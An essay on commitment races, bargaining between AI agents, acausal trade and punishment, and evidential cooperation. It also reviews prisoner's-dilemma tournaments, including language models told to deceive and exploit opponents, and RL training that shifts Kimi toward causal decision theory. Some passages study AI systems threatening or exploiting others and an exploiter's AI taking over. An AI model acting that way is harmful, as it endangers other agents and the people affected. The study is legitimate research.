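If the driver who locks the steering wheel always wins at Chicken, each driver wants to lock it first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes the general problem for agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves. They therefore want to commit before they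 learn what others have committed to, even though they would make better commitments if they thought longer.

Which agent is "first" here depends on what each knows when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that learns of another's commitment before making its own is behind, because it will then adapt to that commitment. Two agents that never communicate can still race if each can work out what the other would do.

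If both commit without knowing about each other, the result can be terrible. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

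For example, suppose A could gain at most 10 and B at most 6. They can both gain 6, but each further unit for A reduces B's gain by 1.5. The Nash solution gives them 6 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each about 71 per cent of its maximum, which is 7.14 for A and 4.29 for B. If A holds out for 7.14 and B for 6, no deal satisfies both. Each then sees the other as a bully, and they go to war over a fairly small difference.

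Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that act foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. He also disagrees that an updateless agent should fear information. Such an agent can learn whatever it likes and still respond as it would have wanted to before it learned anything, so knowing about a commitment doesn't force it to give in.

Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn freely, but says they must still decide which information should affect their actions. An agent that responds to more information can adapt better to some opponents, but others can exploit it. The right balance depends on what the agent initially expected others to do, and agents can start with different expectations. Greater intelligence may not settle this. Soto compares it with trying to beat a copy of yourself at Go, which doesn't get easier as you improve, because the copy improves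 too.

DiGiovanni similarly argues that if two updateless agents each refuse to let the other's choice influence them, they are back to playing Chicken simultaneously. With the payoffs above, if an agent thinks the other will swerve with probability s, its expected payoff is 3s for driving straight and 1 + s for swerving, so it should drive straight if s is more than one half. If both agents think the other is more likely than not to swerve, they both drive straight and crash, even though each chose sensibly given its beliefs.

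### Ganging up on bullies

Kokotajlo is still fairly optimistic. In a later discussion, he argued that bullying benefits the bully only if most other agents give in. Many agents will have evolved or learned defences against exploitation, and a bully that meets them wastes resources, gets into fights and may prompt everyone to gang up on it preemptively. He gives the example of kidnapping, which is uncommon because governments suppress it, even though most people would probably pay to free someone they love.

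Joint resistance to the 9-bots doesn't have to be unanimous. Suppose a few 9-bots arrive in a population where a fraction y of the agents would give way to them and the rest name 5 to everyone. The 9-bots average about 9y and everyone else averages about 5, so the 9-bots spread only if y is above five ninths. They can't spread if 45 per cent of the agents refuse to give way.

However, an agent that refuses a 9-bot gets 0 instead of 1. As long as any 9-bots remain, agents that give way do slightly better than agents that refuse, so resistance has the same free-rider problem as other punishment that leaves the punisher worse off. The victims can't rely on selection to maintain resistance.

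This is the best case for joint retaliation in bargaining, but it would target bullies, whatever their decision theory. A CDT agent that names 5 to other agents gives them no reason to resist. CDT agents would even benefit from the resistance, because bullies can easily exploit them.

Another participant was less hopeful about Kokotajlo's argument. People are often bad at resisting threats, and AI systems that learn from people or defer to them may be no better. Exploitation could also become much worse. Today's exploiters have to keep their victims alive and working, but a future exploiter might demand that its victims build an AI that serves the exploiter and then let that AI take over.

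### Refusing some of the time

An agent can resist unfair offers without refusing all of them. Yudkowsky suggests that a responder in the ultimatum game who regards $5 as fair should accept a $4 offer with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if the responder accepts, and 5/6 of $6 is $5, so the proposer averages slightly less than the $5 from an equal split. The table shows the limiting case for each offer, and the responder accepts slightly less often than this.

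| Offer | Proposer would keep | Chance of acceptance just under | Proposer averages just under | Responder averages about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

A responder who refused every offer below $5 would get nothing in all of these cases. Refusing only some of the time also lets the two sides often reach a deal when they honestly disagree about what is fair. If the proposer sincerely believes that a 6 to 4 split is fair, they still reach a deal about five times out of six, and the proposer has no reason to exaggerate what it thinks is fair.

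Samin applies the rule to a version of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. The fair result gives each driver 2. When the other driver has committed to going straight, the responder should swerve about 97 per cent of the time. The committed driver then averages just under 2, so he gains nothing by committing. A few crashes are enough to achieve this because the loss from each is so large, but they also lower the responder's average to about −3.8, compared with −1 if she always swerved.

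A CDT agent can use the rule too, if it binds itself in advance and others can see that it has.

DiGiovanni objects that the rule works only if others respond to it. The responder chose its policy before seeing the proposer's demand, because it didn't want to be exploited. The proposer may have reasoned the same way and committed to demanding $6 whatever the responder's policy is. In that case the responder deters nobody and gets $3.33 on average instead of $4.

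Suppose a proportion f of proposers will offer $5 if they see this rule, and the rest have already fixed their offer at $4. The rule gets the responder 5f + 3.33(1 − f) on average. If it always gave in, and proposers still offered $4, it would get $4. The rule is better if f is above 40 per cent. (If proposers would offer less to an agent that always gives in, the threshold is lower.)

The rule would also be safe if all capable agents settled on fair demands for the same reasons, but DiGiovanni doubts that they would. Even if two agents endorse the same decision theory, they may describe the problem differently, notice different evidence, approximate ideal reasoning differently, or have learned to bargain with different kinds of opponents. Fair demands are probably less risky than harsh ones in general, because more agents will accept them, but he thinks some agents may have values or expectations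 that make harsh demands seem worth the risk.

Yudkowsky has proposed another safeguard, in which both sides accept somewhat worse outcomes when they disagree about what is fair. Each lists outcomes that get steadily worse for itself and slightly worse for the other, such as 100 each, then 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98, and they look for an outcome on both lists. Neither can gain by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness, and they avoid the worst result. DiGiovanni replies that an aggressive agent might still refuse to take part. If it expects the other side to back down from a fight, it may prefer to keep the fight dangerous, because the other side would demand more if it knew the worst result couldn't happen.

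### Making conflict less costly

Researchers have recently looked for ways to reduce the harm done when bargaining fails, without first having to settle what is fair. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, published an agenda for work on "safe Pareto improvements". The term comes from a 2022 paper by the two researchers who devised the box offer, and means a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with.

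In the agenda's example of the danger, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they learn that the demands are incompatible. Each could promise to back down if the demands conflict, but may fear that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

Renegotiation programs are one remedy. Suppose A demands 50 per cent and B demands 80 per cent. If they disagree, both will try to take control, and B will also set off a doomsday device. Each can submit a program that keeps its original demand but adds a clause to fight without the device if they fail to agree and the other's program has a similar clause. Both do better than if B had used the device, and neither has weakened its demand.

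Surrogate goals give threateners something else to threaten. An agent that might be blackmailed starts to treat some harmless event, such as the destruction of a worthless token, as if it were as bad as the harm it really fears. It gives in to threats against the token exactly as often as it would have given in to the original threats. If the token is slightly easier to threaten, blackmailers will target it instead, and when they carry out a threat, the agent loses only the token.

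The main difficulty is that agents may demand more if they expect conflict to be less harmful. In the Chicken table above, driving straight is the better choice if the other driver is more than 50 per cent likely to swerve. If a crash gave each driver 0.5 instead of 0, 33 per cent would be enough. The Center responds that agents should bargain as if conflict were as bad as before, and that others should join the arrangement only if it doesn't raise anyone's demands. It isn't yet clear how they could check this. One proposal is to compare an agent's demands with what they would be if the other side didn't take part. A stricter test is whether the agent made larger demands because it knew in advance that the other side would take part.

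The agents must also agree on which improvement to use, since some favour one side more than the other. DiGiovanni and others (2024) describe conditions under which each agent would prefer to take part and end up no worse off than if it had given in completely. The Center says these results rely on assumptions it would like to relax or understand better.

Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making its other commitments, because otherwise an agent with nothing at stake might set the demands. The Center expects AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that developers could rule them out by accident. For example, if developers forbade a system to change its values without human approval, and a war then killed all the humans, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal.

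An agent that ignores acausal deals could use many of these arrangements. Renegotiation programs can read one another, and blackmailers can observe a surrogate goal before they decide what to threaten, so a CDT agent has a causal reason to adopt either one early enough to influence the other side.

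## Can retaliation reach an agent with which no contact is possible?

Renegotiation programs and surrogate goals work because other agents can see them in time. But a large enough universe probably contains civilisations so far apart that no signal from one will ever reach the other. They could still have something to offer each other, because agents can care about what happens in places they can't affect. People hope, for example, that strangers in a distant country are well, or wish that somebody long dead had suffered less.

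### A trade without contact

Critch's *Acausal normalcy* describes two civilisations that have no contact with each other. One cares about animal welfare and the other about beautiful paperclips. The first makes some beautiful paperclips, and the second gives some animals happy lives. Each does its part because it has worked out that civilisations like the other probably exist and will probably do their part if civilisations like itself do.

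Two agents that can't make contact can't learn anything specific about each other. Each can only estimate how often life evolves, what that life tends to want and how it tends to reason. Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the trade barrier for AI systems, models this with separate rooms, each of which may contain an agent. An agent can affect only its own room, where it can give up some of what it wants in order to make things that other agents want.

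The usual ways of enforcing a bargain are missing when agents can't make contact. Word of a cheater can't spread to other partners, its victims can't find or reach it, and no court has power in both places. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, points out that others can reward or punish behaviour only if they observe it. In ordinary cooperation, an agent that can convincingly pretend to help therefore has a causal reason to pretend. Without contact, pretending is useless because nobody is watching. Oesterheld explained in his *Invitation to comment on a draft* of the paper that agents don't need to check on each other either. A player facing its copy doesn't have to see the copy's move if it already knows that the copy reasons as it does.

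Armstrong excludes cases where an AI system tries to predict how an older system will treat it if they later meet. That prediction is about a future causal encounter, and a CDT agent can make it too.

### What an ignoring agent gives up

Suppose each of Critch's civilisations gives up little to help the other at first, but gives up more for each further unit of help. In Armstrong's version, a civilisation that provides x units of what the other wants gives up x²/2 units of what it wants itself. If both provide x, each gains x − x²/2, which is highest when x is 1. Each then receives 1 unit and gives up 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5.

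A CDT agent provides nothing, because providing x leaves it worse off by x²/2 and doesn't cause its partner to provide anything in return. If its partner expects this, the partner also provides nothing, and both miss the gain of 0.5.

But a distant partner can't know that this particular agent follows CDT. Let t be the chance that a partner exists and trades. A trader that provides x expects tx in return, so it does best by providing t, and gains t²/2 on average. An ignoring agent that the others can't distinguish from a trader receives t from each trader and provides nothing, so it gains t² on average, twice as much.

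| Chance that a partner exists and trades | Each trader provides | Each trader gains | A hidden ignoring agent gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The first row is for a single agent that ignores the deal and is too rare to affect the percentage. This agent loses nothing by ignoring the deal. Agents with its goal lose when most of them ignore such deals, because distant traders will then expect nothing from them and do nothing for them.

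Among neighbours, hidden CDT agents multiply because their payoffs let them leave more offspring. When agents trade at a distance, each uses its own region's resources, but the benefits it gets in return arrive elsewhere. Paperclips in another galaxy can't feed anyone at home. Selection within a region should therefore favour agents that don't trade, however much the traders value what they get. The effect might be weak, since people care about many things that don't affect their reproduction, and a civilisation that controls its own design may no longer be subject to much selection. Still, an agent that ignores acausal deals seems safer from competition when the other traders are distant than when it has neighbours who can read its code.

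### Smaller networks and unusual agents

The table also illustrates what Armstrong calls a double decrease. If the chance that a partner exists and trades falls from 100 to 50 per cent, a trader's gain falls by three quarters, because there are half as many traders to receive from and each provides half as much.

Many things can lower that chance. The agents may not exist, or they may have incompatible goals or different ideas of a fair exchange. Designers may also build agents that refuse to trade, which makes trade less worthwhile for everyone else. After devising his barrier, Armstrong wondered, half seriously, whether he had imposed a tariff on the whole network. Commenters doubted it, partly because they thought not much of this trade was happening yet.

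The loss doesn't always compound. If three agents know that the others exist and trade, and helping one is separate from helping another, each gains 1. If one drops out, the other two gain 0.5 each, so a trader's gain falls only in proportion to its number of partners. Armstrong notes that the larger network has an extra advantage if one action can serve several goals more efficiently than separate actions would.

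Unusual agents have less to gain from trading and less reason to take part. Suppose a civilisation of a million people gives one of them control of all its resources, and by chance she reasons differently from the rest. Distant agents know only what such civilisations typically do, so her decision has about a one-in-a-million bearing on how they treat her civilisation. She can therefore refuse to trade and lose almost nothing. If her goal is also unusual, probably nobody elsewhere is working on it anyway. The civilisation can't plan to exploit this, because if civilisations tended to choose people like her, distant agents would expect refusals.

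Armstrong concludes that there might be no acausal trade at all if all agents were unusual enough, but the number of possible agents may be so large that a lot of trade happens anyway. He warns that a trader's biases affect whom it thinks it is trading with, because its partners exist only in its head.

### Three things a punisher needs

If distant agents can help each other, they can presumably harm each other too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the mechanism in general terms in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). A powerful being could influence agents outside the region it controls by changing things inside that region that those agents care about. The changes would depend on its model of how those agents act.

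To punish an agent it cannot contact, the punisher must have within its reach something the agent values. It can mistreat animals if the agent cares about animals everywhere, but it has nothing to harm if the agent cares only about its own survival or its own planet. Any harm it does also affects everyone else with the same values, including agents that trade faithfully.

The punisher also needs a reliable estimate of the target's policy. If it knows only that 30 per cent of animal lovers refuse to trade, it can only punish all animal lovers or none. Simulations might provide better information. Tom Davidson, in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, suggests that any simulation of a world like ours would reveal who ends up with power after advanced AI is developed, what they value and whether they want to trade. Even someone who ran the simulation for entertainment could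 sell the results. But these results would describe what tends to happen in worlds of a certain type. The punisher would have to simulate a particular agent quite accurately to single it out.

Finally, the target's choice must depend on the punishment it expects. Suppose the target would lose 0.5 units by trading, and a punisher whose predictions are right 90 per cent of the time will do 2 units of harm to anyone it expects to refuse. Leaving aside any benefits from the trade, an LDT agent whose choice is linked to the prediction expects to lose 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 units by complying and 1.8 by refusing. It has a reason to comply, unless its policy is to ignore threats of this kind.

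A CDT agent assigns the same probability p to being punished whether or not it complies. It expects to lose 0.5 + 2p by complying and 2p by refusing, so it refuses. Raising the harm from 2 to 2 million adds the same amount to both expected losses, so the agent still refuses. Even if it is almost certain that it will be punished and dreads it, complying still looks like an extra loss of 0.5. A punisher that can predict this refusal gains nothing by making the threat, as with any purely acausal threat.

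The threat can't make the agent rewrite itself or prevent mutations either, so it can only work on designers.

### Deterring the designer

A designer who weighs acausal influence may be deterred from building a CDT agent, even though the agent itself can't be deterred. Suppose she also cares about animals everywhere, the punisher can do 2 units of harm, and building a trader instead of an ignoring agent would leave her 0.5 units worse off. If she thinks building an ignoring agent raises the probability of punishment by d, the threat deters her when 2d is greater than 0.5, which means d must be above 25 percentage points.

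If she is one of a thousand designers who decide independently, and the punisher knows only their average behaviour, d is about 0.1 per cent. The harm would then have to exceed 500 units to deter her. If all thousand reason alike and know that they do, d could be close to 100 per cent, and a much smaller harm would deter her.

But designers who reason alike already have a good reason to build traders. On Armstrong's figures, each gains 0.5 if they all build traders and nothing if they all build agents that ignore acausal deals, because distant traders will expect to be ignored and stop contributing. The prospect of losing this trade deters the designers without anyone spending resources on punishment. Punishment adds to the deterrent only if the designers have little to gain from trade, for example because few distant agents can produce what they want. Even then, an agent has reason to adopt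 a policy of punishing only if it believes the policy is linked to what the designers decide.

### Deals with agents that don't exist

Acausal trade might seem to extend even to agents that never existed. On this view, an agent should ignore the fact that it exists and serve a compromise between the goals of all possible agents, weighted by how likely each was to exist.

Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, argues that no existing agent would profit from a deal with an agent that doesn't exist. Suppose Omega tells an agent that someone with radically different values had a 50 per cent chance of being born in its place. The agent could promote those values, but the other agent doesn't exist and so can't do anything in return. Armstrong compares the deal to insurance against never existing, which an agent could buy only once it exists and no longer needs it.

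The argument resembles the case for paying in a counterfactual mugging, where an agent can profit by committing before the coin lands. Here, though, the agent couldn't have committed earlier, because it didn't exist. A fully updateless agent might still accept the deal, since it chooses its policy as if it hadn't yet learned that it exists. Armstrong answers that an agent that started out refusing would never have a profit motive to change its mind.

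He allows some exceptions. If somebody simulated both possible agents beforehand, the simulations could gain from a deal, and an agent that isn't sure whether it is such a simulation might gain too. If the other agent really exists in some unreachable world, the deal is ordinary acausal trade. And if a large network of agents had committed to enforcing the compromise, an agent could come to benefit from joining it. An enforcer would face the same three requirements as any distant punisher, so a CDT agent would still see no reason to join unless the network could physically reach it.

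### Cooperation across large worlds

Oesterheld's paper is the main source for an idea now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The paper starts from a game that Douglas Hofstadter devised, in which 20 people receive the same letter and can't communicate. Each can give $2 to every other participant or take $5 for themselves. Each gets $38 if everyone gives and $5 if everyone takes. Taking always earns a participant $5 more, but if they all reason alike, each does better by giving.

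Oesterheld argues that agents throughout a large universe are in a similar position. For example, a civilisation that wants only to reduce suffering may have almost eliminated it at home. It can do 1 more unit of good by its own standards or 100 units by the standards of civilisations elsewhere. If it chooses the 100 units, it has reason to expect that others facing similar choices do the same, and that some of them will reduce suffering where much of it remains.

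This doesn't require a detailed model of any particular partner. A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) suggests that a commitment race makes little sense here, probably because nobody is trying to influence how a particular partner responds.

The help doesn't have to be mutual, either. A civilisation may help one that can never repay it, because this makes it more likely that others who reason the same way will help those who can't repay them. But Oesterheld thinks cooperators can safely exclude agents that don't cooperate in this way at all, because every cooperator knows that this rule won't affect her. Any stricter rule is risky, because an agent that looks for reasons to exclude others should expect others to look for reasons to exclude it.

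His arithmetic explains why an ignoring agent would be left out. Suppose two agents can each give the other a benefit or keep a smaller one. Giving is worthwhile if the benefit received is greater than the benefit kept, divided by

P(C|C) − P(C|D)

where P(C|C) is the chance that the other gives if you do, and P(C|D) is the chance that it gives if you don't. If their choices match 80 per cent of the time, the difference is 0.6, so the benefit must be at least five thirds of what each could have kept. For an agent that never gives, both probabilities are 0, and no benefit is large enough.

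Oesterheld's theory predicts that agents that ignore acausal deals are left out and lose the gains from cooperation, but it doesn't predict sanctions. He advises cooperators against even spending time on how others might cheat, because others who reason alike would waste their time too. That seems to apply more strongly to punishment, since cooperators who spent resources on punishment would have to expect similar agents to do the same.

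Excluded agents may also still get many of the benefits of cooperation, because cooperators promote goals in their own regions and can't restrict the benefits to one another. If enough cooperators value animal welfare, distant civilisations will promote it, and a CDT agent that cares about animals everywhere gets what it wants without contributing. It misses out only if few cooperators share its goal.

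The effect of exclusion also depends on an agent's power. Oesterheld imagines a list of participants who can each help only those further down. No one can help the first participant, so once she knows her position, she does better by keeping her $5, unless she committed earlier to giving it away or is updateless. An agent that knows it is the most powerful therefore has little to fear from exclusion.

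In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that evidential cooperation should affect what humans or early AI systems do. He thinks agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, the agents most correlated with you already want what you want, and you would gain little by compromising with the rest. An agent that ignores acausal deals would then lose much less than Oesterheld's examples suggest.

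### Norms without contact

Critch thinks trades between pairs of civilisations matter less than the norms of what he calls acausal society. In his view, a civilisation does better by producing what many others value than by looking for one partner, and it has some influence over what the others value and tolerate. He expects widely shared norms to include respect for boundaries, such as getting a civilisation's consent before visiting it.

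On his account, civilisations can reach such norms by reasoning about each other, without simulations. He relies on Payor's Lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem. Let x be the statement "civilisations support this norm". Suppose, provably, that they will support it as soon as there is a proof of the conditional "if x is provable, then x is true". The argument is short:

1. If x is true, the conditional is true as well.
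2. So a proof of x would also give us a proof of the conditional.
3. By assumption, a proof of the conditional leads civilisations to support the norm. So if x is provable, it is true.
4. That conclusion is the conditional itself, and we have just proved it. By assumption, civilisations therefore support the norm.

The strongest response Critch mentions is an embargo, in which civilisations refuse to take part in certain kinds of trade. This is a form of withholding, and it applies to what agents trade, regardless of their decision theory. He also expects the norms to tolerate civilisations that take time to work out what to endorse, since nearly everyone would want that tolerance for themselves. One commenter on his essay expects would-be exploiters to drop out of the set of cooperation partners automatically. The commenter adds that some beings might punish defection out of pride or honour,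 even if it left them worse off, but doesn't explain how they could do so without contact.

A critic of the essay agrees with thinking about the acausal economy as a whole, but isn't convinced that proofs are the right model for it, because searching for proofs is too slow for realistic agents and nobody knows how to extend the argument much beyond FairBots in a prisoner's dilemma. The critic adds that human morality may be a poor guide to the norms. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals and have a norm against them that we keep breaking. Critch himself doubts that the norms are compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically.

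### The cosmic host

Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean any beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligent AI systems, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists and may have norms, which its members could establish by modelling each other without ever meeting.

Bostrom argues that we have moral and prudential reasons to respect these norms and to build AI systems that will respect them. The prudential reason is that what happens to us, or to things we care about, may depend on whether we comply. This is the closest any of the three writers comes to predicting sanctions, but Bostrom doesn't specify penalties or explain who would carry them out. He does suggest that the host may care more about how cooperative a new AI system is than about its goals, and that how cooperative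 it is may depend partly on its decision theory. An AI system that ignored acausal considerations might therefore be a less welcome member and a less valuable trading partner.

Some of Bostrom's cases involve later contact. A young civilisation may eventually meet an older one, or build an AI system that joins the host and gains power over its makers. If we live in a simulation, its operators can already reach us but may have reasons to hold back for now. In all these cases, any punishment would be causal, so even a CDT agent might comply to avoid it.

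*What can we say about the cosmic host* questions whether the idea of a cosmic host can tell us anything concrete or is mostly unfalsifiable. The idea relies on assumptions about what advanced AI systems would want, whether aliens are rational and expansionist, and whether very different minds would come to think alike. Bostrom doesn't explicitly say that the host's members are rational, but he describes them as basing their choices on models of each other, which seems to require it. If many of them don't reason this way, they may have no common norms, and an agent trying to avoid their punishment couldn't know what they wanted.

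## What have tournaments and trained models shown?

Nobody can observe how distant civilisations treat agents that ignore acausal deals, but people can study programs and language models, and have run prisoner's dilemmas between them for years. These games test whether agents that can read each other's code use that ability to exclude defectors. More recent work also examines whether training makes a model reason like a CDT agent.

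### A contest between visible programs

In 2013, a member of LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the discussion of LDT, invited others to submit programs for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each program received its opponent's source code and had a few seconds to choose a move. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with a particular program that always cooperates.

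Twenty-one programs entered, and each played all the others once. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists the winner as Margaret Sy, with 39 points, followed by entries with 38 and 36. All three programs moved at random without looking at the other player's code, and Sy's defected 80 per cent of the time.

Luck has a large effect on scores in a single run with so many random moves. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, though they behaved identically. A participant later ran the contest another 100 times and averaged the scores, which changed the ranking.

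| Entrant | How the program played | Original score | Average over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Defected against all but the three unconditional cooperators | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Always defected | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected at random, 50% of the time | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | Defected at random, 50% of the time | 38 | 32.0 |
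| CooperateBot | Always cooperated | 24 | 26.1 |

The two best programs therefore defected against nearly every opponent. Selbram's program would copy any opponent that simulated it properly, and selbram had expected it to meet many such opponents and cooperate with them. No opponent passed its test, so it always defected.

Few opponents punished it for this, and many didn't even withhold cooperation. Another participant examined the programs that cooperated with selbram's and found that all but two would also have cooperated with a simple DefectBot. If a lone defector got 3 points and mutual defection gave each player 1, as in the payoffs used here, selbram's average score implies that about eight of its 20 opponents cooperated with it.

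This is weak evidence about what capable agents would do. Entrants had to write in the programming language Scheme, which put many people off. One commenter's explanation was that most people submitted something very simple, while the few who wrote elaborate programs planned for equally elaborate opponents. The commenter expected random programs to do terribly in a second contest, because opponents could easily detect them and defect.

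Quinn designed his program to harm some of its opponents. It waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that simulated it twice ran out of time and got 0 instead of 1. Quinn assumed that those opponents would defect anyway and thought he "might as well lower their score by 1". The delay didn't reduce his own score, and he didn't mean it to teach anyone a lesson. Lowering a rival's score helps when the first-place finisher wins a prize, and several participants complained that the prize had turned a game with mutual gains into a winner-take-all contest.

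### A hundred rounds instead of one

A follow-up contest in 2014 let programs respond to defection. Eleven programs played matches of 100 rounds and could simulate each other before every move. Low scorers dropped out after each stage, and the organiser ran the whole contest 1,000 times.

DefectBot never survived the first stage. In 963 of the 1,000 contests, the same three programs reached the end and tied after cooperating with each other throughout the final stage. All three used simulation to predict whether an opponent would punish defection. They generally cooperated if it would and defected otherwise, so they exploited programs that were too forgiving and stopped cooperating with those that defected first.

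These programs had causal reasons to cooperate, because defecting in one round would have lowered their payoffs in later ones. A CDT agent would respond to the same incentive. The contest shows that unconditional defectors do badly when others can respond to them, but it doesn't test whether CDT agents do badly too.

It also included a case where a program harmed a rival and lost points itself. The program, TatForTit, defected against one of the eventual winners three rounds before the end of their match. The rival's author calculated that this lost TatForTit 2 points and the rival 5. That is a bad trade for an agent that only wants points, but it can be a good one when the lowest scorers are eliminated.

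### Programs written by language models

Until recently, people had to write the programs for these contests. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write them. The researchers first tested whether models could understand such programs, using 239 existing strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperates.

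The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Both figures look comfortably above the 50 per cent recognition that LDT agents need when nearly everyone follows LDT. However, the question doesn't separate programs that cooperate with everyone from those that cooperate only in return, and overall accuracy counts missed defectors and false alarms together. The people who wrote the strategies also weren't trying to deceive a reader.

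In the main experiment, two agents running Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2 each wrote a program. The programs received each other's code and played ten rounds. Each agent then saw the other's program and the results, and wrote a new program for the next ten rounds. They did this ten times per run, and the researchers did ten runs for each pairing.

Some agents were told only to maximise their payoffs. Others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group could use deception where it helped. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains a point by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses two points when the other player takes a coin of that colour.

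Every type of agent generally did best against the cooperative agents, which the other two types exploited moderately. Cooperative agents mostly responded by writing defences against the opponent's last program. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but didn't do much better than them. These descriptions partly depend on another language model, GPT-4o, which classified the programs. Its categories included exploitation and countermeasures, but not punishment that leaves the punisher worse off.

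The programs read their opponents' code most in the first set of rounds and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on variants of tit for tat, which use only the history of play. Much of the cooperation therefore seems to have come from repetition, as in the 2014 contest, rather than from commitments that depend on the other program's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention an earlier study in which agents trained by reinforcement learning failed to reach cooperative equilibria even though they were transparent to each other.

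They then used the average payoffs to calculate which types would spread if a type's share grew whenever that type earned more than the population average. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones, so the result depended on the starting shares.

Those types differ in their instructions, not in their decision theories. An agent that wants to maximise its payoff could reason causally or treat its opponent's choice as linked to its own, and the experiment doesn't reveal which. The experiment therefore tests whether visible code helps cooperative agents survive, but not whether agents that ignore logical correlation do worse. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also describes using language models to interpret other agents' programs,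 and extends the approach to Level-Based Foraging, a game in which players sometimes have to work together to collect food.

### Training a model against its own copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment that comes closer to the original question about twins. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6 with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat responses that earned high scores. Each of the 32 training prompts described a one-shot game against another instance of the same model with the same prompt. In one, two market stallholders must each decide whether to hold their prices or slash them. The basic payoffs were as follows.

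| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Some prompts raised the payoff for defecting alone from 2 to 10. None of them used words such as "prisoner" or "defect", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

Early in training, Kimi considered both sides of the market-stall problem and decided to hold prices, reasoning that its copy would make the same choice. After 70 training steps, it noted that the other stall's owner was an identical model but still chose to slash prices, because that would earn more whatever the copy did.

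The experimenters then asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct. After training, it was 3.4 times as likely to choose CDT as before. They also gave it the 130 questions on attitudes from DTBench, a set of questions about decision theory that Oesterheld and others published in 2024. On 24 of these, Kimi switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, while 2 answers moved the other way. Only 3 of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, and 7 involved a predictor, as in Newcomb's problem, so the change extended beyond the games used in training.

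Training seems to have made the model more likely to give CDT's answer, but the change was incomplete and inconsistent. When told that LessWrong users strongly favour one-boxing and asked to choose between EDT and CDT, the model chose CDT 12 per cent of the time before training and 25 per cent afterwards. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, it answered yes in none of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. But it never answered yes, before or after training, when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma.

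### Why the grading rewards defection

The model generated a group of 16 responses to each prompt. The experimenters graded each response by the average number of points its move would earn against the other 15. Training then made responses more likely if they scored above the group's average and less likely if they scored below it.

Suppose 12 responses cooperate and 4 defect. A cooperator faces 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, so it averages (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47. A defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 other defectors, so it averages 24/15, or 1.6. The group averages 0.75, so training makes cooperation less likely and defection more likely.

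| Cooperators in the group | A cooperator's grade | A defector's grade | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The defector is about 1.13 points ahead however many others cooperate. But with these payoffs, the group average equals the proportion of responses that cooperate, so it falls as training makes defection more common. Once every response defects, each gets 0, when each could have gotten 1 if all had cooperated.

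This happens because the method compares responses within a group while the rest of the group stays the same, much as a CDT agent compares its options. A model that always cooperated would keep cooperating, because its responses would all get the same grade and there would be nothing to reinforce. But if a model defects even rarely, those defections get higher grades and become more common. Hidden CDT agents spread among cooperators in much the same way.

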